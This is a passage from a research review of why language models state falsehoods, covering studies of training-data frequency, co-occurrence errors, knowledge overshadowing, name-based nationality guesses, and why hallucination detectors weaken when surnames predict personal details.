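In Arabic, nearly all of the rule's mistakes were facts that the model recalled despite low counts. Liu and colleagues attribute many such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. For these facts, the model's internal representations of the Arabic and English questions were more similar than for rare facts it got wrong. Guessing may also have helped, because many of the rare facts it recalled were about continents or religions, which have few possible answers.

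The study adds to the evidence on rare facts and shows that a count in one language can understate how much a model has learned. But it covers only one model, and the researchers did not change the corpus to test cause and effect.

### Frequent companions

The usual example of a co-occurrence error is naming Toronto as the capital of Canada. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) presents it as a hypothetical in which "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times and with "Ottawa" 19 times, so a model that relies on co-occurrence answers "Toronto". *GPT as a Monte Carlo Language Tree* (2025) later reported that two small open models, GPT-Neo 125M and 2.7B, gave this answer, and attributed it to co-occurrence. That explanation is plausible, but Toronto is the capital of the province of Ontario, so true sentences also put "Toronto" next to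 "capital" and "Canada". Any of these associations could have produced the error.

Kang and Choi's real evidence comes from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Canada is" and counted documents in its training corpus, the Pile. These are five of its errors, with the number of documents that mention each answer together with the subject:

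| Fact | Correct answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where Tim Mitchell was born | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where *La Promesse* was created | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Where Yutaka Abe died | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Who owns Bell Labs | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Where Were Ilu is | Ethiopia (129) | Israel (254) |

The Bell Labs error is the most useful for separating the two claims. Nokia appears with Bell Labs in 1,744 documents, so the correct pairing is not rare, but Google appears with Bell Labs about three times as often. This is close to Osei and Voss's position.

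In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often in the training text than the correct one did. This share was 95% for facts whose correct answer almost never appeared with the subject, and 0% for facts whose correct answer appeared in nearly every document about the subject. Kang and Choi conclude that words that often appear with a subject reduce accuracy most on rare facts.

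Part of that pattern is arithmetic, and a model that chose wrong answers at random would show some of the same trend. If the correct answer almost never appears with the subject, nearly any wrong answer that appears at all will have a higher count, while no wrong answer can have a higher count if the correct one appears in every document about the subject.

Another of their results is harder to explain this way. For the rarest facts, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared on average in 26% of the documents about the subject, compared with 1% for the correct answers. Random wrong answers would probably not appear so often. Frequent co-occurrence with the subject therefore seems to cause some errors, but it is far from the only cause, because in the other 62% of cases the wrong answer was not the more frequent one.

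On this test, the shortcut of choosing whichever plausible answer appeared most often with the subject was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J. Kang and Choi found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were still more accurate when the subject and the correct answer appeared together more often. They counted co-occurrences in the Pile because the models' actual training data is unknown. They report only accuracy for these larger models, so their result supports the claim about rare facts but doesn't show that the models replaced correct answers with words that appeared more often with the subject.

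In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu found that models fine-tuned on a small amount of text about new facts tend to learn which words appear together instead of how the things those words name are related.

### Changing the frequencies

Counts alone can't show whether frequency causes the wrong answers, but two experiments from 2026 changed the frequencies directly. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text and added practice sentences comparing, for example, the areas of two countries. Brazil is about fifteen times as large as France, but the corpus mentions France about three times as often. A model that picks the name mentioned more often will wrongly answer that France is larger.

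Early in training, the models tended to pick the country named more often in the training text. This tendency peaked after 200 steps and mostly faded by 1,000. It was much weaker when the researchers chose training text that mentioned all countries about equally often, which shows that the uneven frequencies were a cause. Even late in training, models trained on the ordinary, uneven text were more accurate when the correct country was also the more frequent one.

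After using frequency as a shortcut, the models with few or no practice sentences began to favor whichever country came first, or whichever came last, and never learned to compare areas. Chan and colleagues found the same order of stages in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some stages were missing for some tasks and sizes.

This experiment is about how common a name is overall, not how often it appears with the subject. Overall fame doesn't always matter, and it does not explain why models confuse similar scientists. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, came closer to testing the effect of how often a name and a fact appear together. They invented 50 pairs of people, gave each pair four facts in common, and trained three existing models further on text about them. They varied how often the text linked one of the shared facts to one person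 and not the other.

All three models shifted toward the person who had appeared with the fact more often:

| Model | Preference score with equal exposure | Preference score with the most unequal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The shared facts were true of both people, so the shift came from frequency, not false text. This is the most direct support for the claim about frequent companions. But the effect was small in Llama-3.2, and Tong and colleagues trained only the last four layers of pretrained models. They also measured how far the models' preferences moved, which doesn't show how often such a shift would produce a false answer about a real person or company.

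### What else a count measures

Subjects with high counts are usually famous, and famous people tend to have longer, more carefully edited articles that describe them in more ways. Frequency and quality could therefore both contribute to the accuracy gap. Deleting documents doesn't separate the two effects, because it removes good and bad text together.

Questions about rarely mentioned facts might also be harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by letting people read the relevant text before answering. People were most accurate on the questions with few relevant documents in the training data, and models given the right Wikipedia paragraph showed a similar pattern. The questions about rare facts were therefore probably not confusing or badly written. Neither the people nor the models had to answer from memory, so these results don't show whether the facts are equally easy to memorize.

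In Mallen and colleagues' test, the subject's popularity predicted how accurately models answered 15 of the 16 types of question. The exception was questions about the subject's country, which models answered accurately whether or not the subject was well known. Mallen and colleagues suggest that models could often guess the country from the subject's name.

Page views have problems of their own. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared them with actual exposure in the open Dolma corpus. They searched 7.4 trillion tokens for the names of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products. They also repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular, and turned the choices into a ranking. The table shows how closely page views and the larger model's ranking matched exposure, where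 1 is perfect agreement on the order and 0 is none:

| Names compared | Page views and exposure | Larger OLMo model's ranking and exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| Most frequent | 0.408 | 0.509 |
| Least frequent | 0.101 | 0.308 |

The figures for all names look strong partly because the researchers chose only the most and least frequent names of each type, which are easy to tell apart. Among the least frequent names, page views barely predicted exposure. Mallen and colleagues' measure can therefore separate famous subjects from obscure ones, but it poorly predicts which of two obscure subjects a model has seen more often.

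Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. However, all the correlations they report are with exposure, and none directly compares the judgments with page views. The study also tested judgments of popularity, not knowledge of facts. It suggests that a model would rank Voss above Osei in popularity if her name were much more common in the training text, but not that it would call her the chief executive.

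Researchers have to estimate counts for closed commercial models from open corpora, as Kandpal and colleagues did for GPT-3. These estimates may be reasonable for ranking facts, because facts ranked similarly by count across the five open corpora they compared, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. But the estimates can't account for what a developer removed, repeated or bought from a publisher. Researchers could estimate that Voss is more common than Osei in a closed model's training data, but they couldn't count the pages the model learned from or trace a particular wrong answer to them.

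## Can a model trained only on true sentences still state falsehoods?

Researchers who write a model's training text themselves know how often each fact appears and can leave out false statements. Models trained on such text still give wrong answers. One reason is overshadowing, in which a more frequent fact suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording.

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing". In one of its examples, a user asks for female researchers in deep learning and the model names Yoshua Bengio, which fits "deep learning" but ignores "female". In a follow-up by the same group, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), a model asked for a "famous singer in North Korea" names Kim Jong Un. As with Voss at Corvane, true sentences alone could cause the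 error.

### Popular and rare statements

The definition starts with two sets of true statements that share most of their words. The popular set has m statements and the rare set has n:

| Set | Shared words | Distinguishing word | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | A famous … in North Korea is | politician | Kim Jong Un |
| Rare | A famous … in North Korea is | singer | A singer's name |

Overshadowing occurs when a question contains the word that distinguishes the rare set from the popular one, but the model gives the popular set's answer, much as it would if that word were missing.

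The relative hallucination rate, R, measures how often this happens. It is the share of rare questions that get the popular answer, divided by the share of popular questions that get it. If a model names Kim for 36% of the singer questions and 90% of the politician questions, R is 0.36/0.90, or 40%. Dividing adjusts for models that haven't fully learned the popular answer.

Zhang and colleagues relate R to three quantities. Relative popularity, P, is m/n. Relative length, L, is the number of tokens in the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the number in the distinguishing words alone. S is the number of parameters in the model. (P and S meant other things in the formula from Smith and colleagues.)

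Suppose a corpus has 500 statements of the politician kind and 20 of the singer kind, so P is 25. If each word is one token, the question has six shared tokens and one distinguishing token, so L is (6 + 1)/1 = 7. Asking for a "pop singer" instead would lower L to (6 + 2)/2 = 4, because a larger share of the question would point to the right answer.

The law states that R rises with the logarithm of each quantity when the other two stay fixed:

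R = α log(P/P₀),  R = β log(L/L₀),  R = γ log(S/S₀)

The other symbols are fitted constants. Multiplying P by five therefore adds the same amount to R whether P goes from 5 to 25 or from 20 to 100. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since it gives negative rates when P is below P₀ and grows without limit as P increases.

For Corvane, the shared words might be "The … of Corvane is" and the distinguishing words "chief executive", so L would be 3. If each relevant page had one such sentence, P would be 6,000/400, or 15. We can't calculate from these values how often a model would name Voss, because the constants come from artificial text.

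### Training on artificial text

The training text consisted of random tokens arranged in groups. When P is 25, each group has 25 popular statements and one rare statement. All 26 share most of their tokens, and the popular ones share an answer, but each statement has its own distinguishing token. A model can therefore ignore that token and be right 25 times out of 26, much like guessing a birthplace from a surname. The average loss from this shortcut is 0.24 bits per answer, and about 77% of it comes from the rare statement.

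Each group has one rare statement no matter how large P is, so raising P adds rivals without removing any support for the correct answer. Most studies of real corpora couldn't make this comparison. If R rises with P, rarity alone can't explain the increase.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch, varying P from 2:1 to 100:1, L from 1:1 to 100:1, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They kept P and L at 5:1 when not varying them. R rose roughly linearly with the logarithms of P, L, and model size.

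The amount of training text is unclear. The paper's text gives 19.6 million tokens but refers to a table that lists 1.96 million, so one figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. The appendix describes 100 groups for each combination of six values of P and six lengths. If the distinguishing part and the answer are one token each, the total is about 3.9 million tokens, closer to the table's figure but still different. All three figures are far smaller than the 6 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix.

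The group then fine-tuned existing models, again from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary-language questions about times, places, gender, negation, logic and arithmetic. The law fitted to random tokens predicted the new error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%. Predicting 54% when the true rate was 50%, for example, would be an error of that size.

In similar tests in the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B when events happened, and R rose from 45.7% at an imbalance of 10:1 to 70.5% at 100:1. For the much smaller Pythia-410M, R rose from 16.5% to 26.3% over the same range. On questions containing "not", R for Llama-2-7B was already 72.7% at 10:1, so the kind of question matters as well as the imbalance.

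Some of the training examples are hardly true sentences, though they don't contradict one another. The researchers used invented facts so that the models couldn't rely on earlier training. One example asks where an event took place, describes a person moving to Paris, and gives the answer "Dubai". Another describes a company moving its headquarters from Paris to London and gives "Istanbul". A model can't work out these answers from the descriptions. The tests show that models can produce these errors without contradictory training text, but they are weaker evidence about facts that come with helpful context, as many real ones do.

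### Evidence from a real corpus and released models

The group looked for overshadowing in ordinary pretraining by prompting OLMo-7B and counting mentions in its open corpus, Dolma. When asked for outstanding male nurses, the model listed soccer players and a woman. The corpus had 112,177 mentions of the more common combination and 5,124 of the rarer one, a ratio of about 22:1. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein, although the ratio was only 1.6:1.

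This is weak evidence for the law. The 2024 paper lists only five prompts, all of which produced errors, and doesn't show how often the model answered similar prompts correctly. The counts also miss relevant text. For female AI scientists, the count was 431 to 0, yet the model's list included one, Fei-Fei Li.

Released models made similar mistakes in a few examples from 2025. Qwen's chat model named Bengio when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning. When asked who wrote a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly included Kaplan, who co-wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. GPT-4o correctly said that a *dead* cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive, but answered 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead". Overshadowing can evidently cause both extrinsic factual errors, as in the first two examples, and misreadings of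 the question, as in the third.

### Why the popular answer wins, and when it stops winning

Zhang and colleagues describe overshadowing as overgeneralization, in which the model applies a useful pattern too widely. In their 2024 experiments, the error rate rose when they increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small and often helps models handle new examples. They also derived a limit on the model's expected error on popular statements, which becomes tighter as m and L increase. This limit agrees with the direction of the law, but the law can't be derived from it because the limit applies to the popular statements, not the rare ones, and one of its terms shrinks with the square root of m instead of following a logarithm.

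In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar groups of random tokens and measured the overshadowing rate after every pass through the training data. The rate often rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero.

Their explanation is that popular statements account for most of the penalty at first, so training mainly improves the model's predictions for those. Once the model has learned them, most of the remaining penalty comes from rare statements, and training starts to improve its predictions for those instead. The earlier example with P at 25 shows how this could happen, since the one rare statement causes 77% of the penalty that remains after the model learns the shortcut.

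Higher values of P led to faster recovery, which seems to conflict with the law. But Huang and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so the models had far fewer exceptions to memorize when P was higher. With six tokens per statement and 2.6 million tokens in all, there are about 72,000 rare statements when P is 5 and about 4,300 when P is 100. The result therefore doesn't show that imbalance is harmless.

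The fall to zero is harder to reconcile with the law. Zhang and colleagues report that they trained their models to convergence and still found substantial overshadowing in a very similar setup. Their law may describe models that haven't finished learning the rare statements. If so, its constants would change with more training.

Real pretraining may often stop before the model recovers from overshadowing too. In the artificial experiments, the model sees every rare statement again on each pass, while an obscure fact on the web may appear only a few times. Huang and colleagues found that recovery took longer with larger datasets and suggested that this is why overshadowing persists in released models, but they didn't test that explanation on a real pretraining corpus.

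### Do larger models overshadow more?

The claim about model size is the least secure part of the law. The 2024 paper gives results on random tokens for five sizes of Pythia, which makes for a fairer comparison than one across different model families:

| Pythia model | R at 10:1 | R at 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
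| 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

The average rises by less than five points from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, which is more than seventeen times its size. At 100:1, the largest does slightly better than the smallest. Phi-2, which also has about 2.8 billion parameters, averages 88.7%, so the gap between the two families at the same size is bigger than the gap between the largest and smallest Pythia models.

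In the 2025 fine-tuning tests, the Pythia and Phi models processed 16 examples at each training step, while the larger models, GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, processed one. The larger models therefore took about 16 times as many steps per pass through the data, which could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

There is much better evidence that larger models recall more rare facts. Besides the results from Kandpal, Smith, Calderon and their colleagues, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) finds that the frequency a fact needs before a model learns it follows a power law in model size, so each tenfold increase in size divides the required frequency by the same factor. The pattern held for invented biographies and, with popularity in place of frequency, for Mallen and colleagues' questions across three families of open models. *Incompressible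 Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the sizes of closed models from their factual knowledge, using obscure facts to tell the models apart. That method would make little sense if larger models generally recalled fewer such facts.

Both claims can still be true, because R doesn't measure accuracy. These invented figures show how a larger model could answer twice as many rare questions correctly and still have a higher R:

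| Result | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare questions answered correctly | 20% | 40% |
| Rare questions given the popular answer | 30% | 54% |
| Rare questions given another wrong answer | 50% | 6% |
| Popular questions answered correctly | 60% | 90% |
| R | 50% | 60% |

The smaller model's mistakes are mostly scattered, while the larger model usually makes the same predictable one. The claims could also both be true if the models were tested at different points in training. Huang and colleagues found that larger models began overshadowing sooner but also recovered sooner, so the larger model could look worse in an early test and better in a later one.

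### Data or architecture?

The overshadowing experiments mainly vary the data. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) instead varied the network's design, or architecture, to test a common view that errors originate in the model's design and that flawed data only amplifies them. They used five pairs of similarly sized models trained on the same corpus. In each pair, the Pythia model used attention, which lets the network draw directly on earlier tokens, while the Mamba model kept a compressed running summary of them.

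On closed-book questions, the architecture made no clear difference. The largest model of each type answered only 3 of 200 questions correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182. But with scores this low, the test was unlikely to detect an advantage for either architecture.

The models differed much more when Sadi and colleagues put a false statement in the prompt, such as a line naming Sydney as Australia's capital among unrelated true statements. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters repeated the falsehood in 648 of 666 cases, and its Mamba counterpart did so in 186. With 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated it in 650 cases and Mamba in 566. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without the added text.

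They conclude that architecture affects whether a flaw in the input becomes an error in the output. However, the prompt required the models to answer using *only* the text, so answering "Sydney" followed the instructions. The false line was also in the prompt, not the training data, so the result may matter for systems that read web pages before answering, but it is weak evidence about false associations learned in pretraining.

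In another experiment, they tested how errors spread within an answer. They took 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims, replaced that fact with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked again from scratch.

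Sadi and colleagues attribute the original mistakes to missing knowledge. That is plausible for such obscure questions, but a model would also fail the same test if it had stored the fact and a more popular one overshadowed it. They proposed checking whether wrong answers matched more frequent rivals, which would have been more relevant to overshadowing, but they didn't do it. They also didn't vary the pretraining data, and they don't claim that architecture matters more than data.

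Training data and architecture can both contribute to a model's false statements. If every answer were equally common, there would be no popular answer to overshadow the others. But imbalance causes errors only if the model and its training method let the common pattern override the distinguishing word. The artificial experiments give good evidence that greater imbalance increases these errors in models that use attention. To find out how much the architecture contributes, researchers could train Pythia and Mamba models on the same groups of statements and compare R at each value of P.

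## What happens when surnames predict personal details?

Language models predicted people's origins from their names well before chatbots became popular. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) tested BERT on the native languages of French-speaking actors. It correctly predicted French for Jean Marais, but predicted Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

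Guesses like these are often right, so they can look like knowledge on a test. Poerner and colleagues took a standard test of factual knowledge and deleted questions about people if BERT linked either part of the person's name to the correct answer. This removed 56% of the questions about nationality and 58% of those about native language. The smaller version of BERT then scored 20.2% on the whole test, down from 22.3%. The drop is small partly because this filter applied to only seven types of question.

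### Invented nationalities

A name can also outweigh the text in a model's input. *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus et al., 2023) gives the example of an article about Jung Lee, "a well-known French writer who was born in Paris". The summarization model BART called Lee one of South Korea's best-known writers.

To test this systematically, they took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country. Everything else stayed the same, including the stated nationality. They then counted the summaries that gave the nationality of the new name. They also asked the pretrained version of BART to guess people's nationalities from their names alone:

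| Origin of the new name | BART summaries with the false nationality | PEGASUS summaries with the false nationality | BART's accuracy when guessing from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% |

Because only the name changed, the name must have caused these errors. PEGASUS, another summarization model, made fewer of them, probably because it copied much longer stretches of the article. Both models produced the false nationality more often for countries that the pretrained model could more accurately identify from people's names, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The pattern was similar for names that didn't come from Wikipedia, so memorized biographies can't fully explain it.

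Maynez and colleagues would call these errors intrinsic, because the summaries contradict the article. But the false nationality comes from an association learned in pretraining. *AdvSumm* (2025) found the same high rates for Asian countries when it repeated the test on BART. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a similar error in the chat model Mistral-7B. The prompt placed Li Wei in Russia, but the model relied on the name's cultural association instead.

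Newer models can often infer a person's country from their name. In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 the names of academic authors and asked it to choose each author's country from a list of 99. It was right 58.6% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing, and 79.1% when they merged the countries into 12 broad groups. They counted the country of the author's institution as correct, so some of GPT-5's apparent mistakes may involve people who had moved abroad.

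When a language model guesses nationality from a name, its errors are probably not random. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) reports that a model took Francis Zé, who is Cameroonian, to be French. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a model that recalled famous people with the same name before guessing. Some of its errors followed the namesakes' nationalities, as when it labeled the Algerian Riad Hammadou French and the Mexican Guillermo Cerda Chilean. But these tests asked for a guess, so a wrong answer is less serious than the same answer to a question about a particular person.

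In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 complete sentences such as "[name] was born in" for made-up people. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the sentence. For each model, they collected more than 8,000 confident answers that they could trace to a superficial cue, such as the apparent origin of the name or the wording of the sentence. The same cues can also produce correct answers. Saynova and colleagues judged that GPT-2 XL probably relied on such cues, rather than memory, for 510 of the 1,209 facts that other researchers had used to study how it recalls what it has memorized.

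Ming and colleagues, however, found evidence against a general drift toward English names. They looked at GPT-4o's answers to 1,041 questions whose answer is a person's name, to see whether it tends to substitute, say, an English name when it can't recall a Japanese one. It answered only 33.6% correctly, but its wrong names had much the same ethnic mix as the right ones. The overall mix could match even if many individual answers didn't, and the result is of little help in judging whether models infer a nationality from a name.

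### Setting the strength of the correlation

In all of these studies, the link between names and origins came from ordinary text, so researchers could not adjust it. To control such links, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people with random first, middle and last names. They gave each person a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to attributes by the same rule as for the Tarrows of Millhaven, and varied the correlation strength ρ.

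The models learned about 10,000 of these people, each from 50 accurate but differently worded passages. One passage describes Gracie Tessa Howell as born in Camden, New Jersey, and working at UnitedHealth Group. Each model went through the text four times, so it read about each person roughly 200 times. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about 5,000 of the 10,000 people.

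When asked about people who weren't in the training text, the models gave the answer linked to the surname more often as ρ increased. This is good evidence that they used the surname as a shortcut.

### Refusing the wrong people

Developers often try to prevent such guesses by training a model to say "I don't know". Wang and colleagues added examples of this answer to the fine-tuning data, using questions about people the model had never seen. They drew these people's names from the same distribution as the known people's, so the model couldn't identify them by an unusual surname. They then tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people.

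As ρ increased, the models answered fewer questions correctly about known people and refused fewer questions about unknown people, guessing instead. Larger models did no better. In a more detailed test of one mid-sized model, nearly all of the decline in correct answers about known people came from needless refusals. The model gave almost no wrong answers about them, even at high ρ.

Both mistakes make sense if the model has mostly learned the surname rule, because it then treats known and unknown Tarrows similarly. Training it to refuse questions about one will make it more likely to refuse questions about the other, and training it to answer will have the opposite effect. A model trained to refuse questions about some attributes was also no better at refusing questions about the rest.

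The finding about size is limited because the largest of these models is small by current standards, and 200 exposures per person is well below the 1,000 that Zhou and Zhang aimed for in their memorization experiment. A larger model, or one with more exposures per person, might distinguish known people from unknown ones more reliably.

### What happened to the detectors

Wang and colleagues also tested whether warning signals could pick out the made-up answers. They compared five detectors:

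| Detector | Warning signal |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | The model gave low probabilities to the tokens in its answer |
| Logit entropy | The model spread its probability over many possible tokens |
| Window entropy | The same, measured over a short stretch of text |
| Attention score | An unusual pattern in how the model's attention linked tokens |
| Linear probe | A simple classifier found signs of an error in the model's internal activations |

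Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0. The detectors' AUROC fell steeply as ρ rose, and by 0.9 most had little value. The researchers repeated the test with SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on a mixture of web pages and the invented profiles, and found the same decline.

The test compared birthplace answers for 2,000 people from the training text with answers for 2,000 people who didn't exist. In the main experiment, the researchers created the second group by changing the middle names of people in the first. Any birthplace given for these invented people counted as a hallucination. The AUROC therefore measures how well a detector separates known people from invented ones, which is not quite the same as separating correct answers from false ones.

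It is less obvious why a strong surname rule should make this harder, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model gave known people a confidence of 0.99 and unknown people 0.90, a detector could still separate the two groups perfectly.

A likely explanation is that the model doesn't bother to memorize people who fit the rule, since it already predicts them well (at ρ = 0.9, each costs only 0.15 bits). Suppose it memorizes only the exceptions. A known person who fits the rule then gets the same confidence as a stranger, which counts as half in the AUROC, while a memorized exception gets a higher one. With 100 possible cities, 90.1% of known people fit the rule when ρ is 0.9, so the AUROC is

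0.099 × 1 + 0.901 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55.

By the same calculation, the AUROC would be 0.75 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.50 when ρ is 0.99. If the model memorized everyone perfectly, the AUROC would stay at 1.0 for any ρ below 1. The AUROC of real models probably lies between these two cases and falls toward chance as the rule gets stronger.

A simpler possibility is that the models overlooked the changed middle names. This can't be the whole explanation, because the strangers in the SmolLM2 test had entirely random names and the detectors still failed.

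The wording of a question can also be the cue. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues linked questions about people's professions to one fixed phrasing. Perplexity had an AUROC of almost 1.0 without this link and a far lower one when the link was strong.

### Testing released models

Wang and colleagues tested four released models (GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B) on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody can set ρ for a model trained on the real web, so they instead estimated how closely each question and its answer were associated on Wikipedia.

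They asked each question ten times and took the model's most common answer. They used another prompt to list the people, places, organizations and other entities in the question and the answer. They then computed the overlap between a question entity and an answer entity, which is the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both divided by the number that mention either. Suppose 40 articles mention Corvane, 25 mention Hanna Voss and 20 mention both. Voss's overlap with Corvane is 20/(40 + 25 − 20), or 0.44. If 10 articles mention Daniel Osei and 8 of them also mention Corvane, his overlap with Corvane is 8/(40 + 10 − 8), or 0.19.

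The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by overlap. In groups with higher overlap, the models rated their confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5. They were also more self-consistent, meaning that a larger share of the ten samples gave the most common answer. These results are hard to interpret because the averages appear to combine right and wrong answers. If answers with high overlap are more often right, higher confidence in them would be justified.

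The detector results are more informative because AUROC compares the wrong answers in each group with the right ones. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, all five detectors did worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. The detectors need access to a model's internal workings, which the interface used for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 doesn't provide, so the evidence that detection fails comes from the two smaller models.

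Even this result is about association, which isn't the same as spurious correlation. The researchers computed overlap from whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. Voss's 0.44 would be misleading in a question about Corvane's chief executive but a good sign in a question about its founder. The score can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't reflect which role the question is about.

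To find out whether an association misled the model, researchers need to compare the overlap for the wrong answer with the overlap for the correct one. Wang and colleagues do this for one question: Which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020? The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

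| | Overlap with "computer scientist" | Overlap with Adve's name |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Computing Machinery (wrong) | 0.0785 | 0.0006 |
| American Academy of Arts and Sciences (correct) | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

The wrong society is about eight times as closely associated with the profession as the correct one, so the model may well have relied on what is typical of computer scientists. But this is one example, chosen to illustrate the effect. In Kang and Choi's similar comparison, the wrong answer co-occurred more often than the correct one in only 38% of GPT-J's errors. Running the same comparison across SimpleQA would show how many of the high-overlap errors fit this explanation.

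### A theorem about confidence

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation using a simpler model called kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts a new point's label from the labels of the training examples, usually giving more weight to nearby ones. The kernel function measures how close two points are.

In this setup, each point on a sphere represents a fact and is labeled +1 or −1. In certain correlated regions, one label applies 99% of the time. Elsewhere, the two labels are equally likely. The average label is therefore 0.98 or −0.98 in the correlated regions (0.99 − 0.01) and 0 elsewhere. The model's confidence is the absolute value of its output, and a detector flags any answer whose confidence is below a fixed threshold.

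They prove results for three versions of this model:

| Version | Training examples | New points in the correlated regions | New points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, so that it ignores individual exceptions | Not memorized | Confident | Not confident |
| Very narrow kernel | Memorized | Not confident | Not confident |
| Fits every example and still generalizes | Memorized | Confident | Not confident |

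The last version is the main theorem. With enough training data, a model that both memorizes its examples and generalizes well gives an output close to 0.98 or −0.98 throughout the correlated regions, including for people it never saw, so a detector with a threshold below 0.98 will miss its errors there. Every unseen person is easy to detect only in the narrow-kernel version, because that model learns nothing about them.

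Much of this follows from what it means to generalize. To predict new labels well, a model must learn that one label is far more likely in the correlated regions, which is the same as being confident there. The formal statement covers every point in those regions, but the proof bounds only an average error, so it supports the claim for nearly all points.

The theorem also leaves a loophole. A model that fits its training data perfectly has a confidence of exactly 1 on every training example and about 0.98 on people it hasn't seen, so a threshold of 0.99 could in principle separate the two groups. But a language model doesn't fit its training text that exactly, and such a small difference would probably disappear.

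The proof assumes that the kernel depends only on the difference between two points and is smooth in a specific sense, that the true pattern is smooth enough for the kernel to represent, and that no two training points are identical. The main theorem also requires that either the number of dimensions grows with the amount of data, or the kernel combines a broad part with a narrow spike that lets it memorize individual examples.

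As a neural network becomes infinitely wide, training it with squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Other researchers have shown that this also holds for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the theorem applies to very large networks, including these transformers.

Applying the theorem to real transformers is a big step, because they have a finite width and their internal representations change during training, whereas the theorem's kernel stays fixed. They also learn to predict tokens rather than minimize squared error, and they rarely fit every example. The paper doesn't show that a language model's kernel meets either of the theorem's two special conditions. However, when small ordinary networks were trained on the sphere data, the AUROC fell steadily as the correlated regions grew.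 The theorem is a plausible explanation of the surname experiments, but it doesn't prove that released models must behave this way.

### Is the confidence wrong?

One could object that the models in these experiments are as confident as they should be. An output of 0.98 in the theorem corresponds to a 99% chance that the label is right, and in the correlated regions the label is right 99% of the time. Confidence in the surname guesses would also match their accuracy, as it does for unseen Tarrows, if the strangers in the experiment were real people from the same population. The detectors look so bad partly because the researchers counted all of those guesses as hallucinations.

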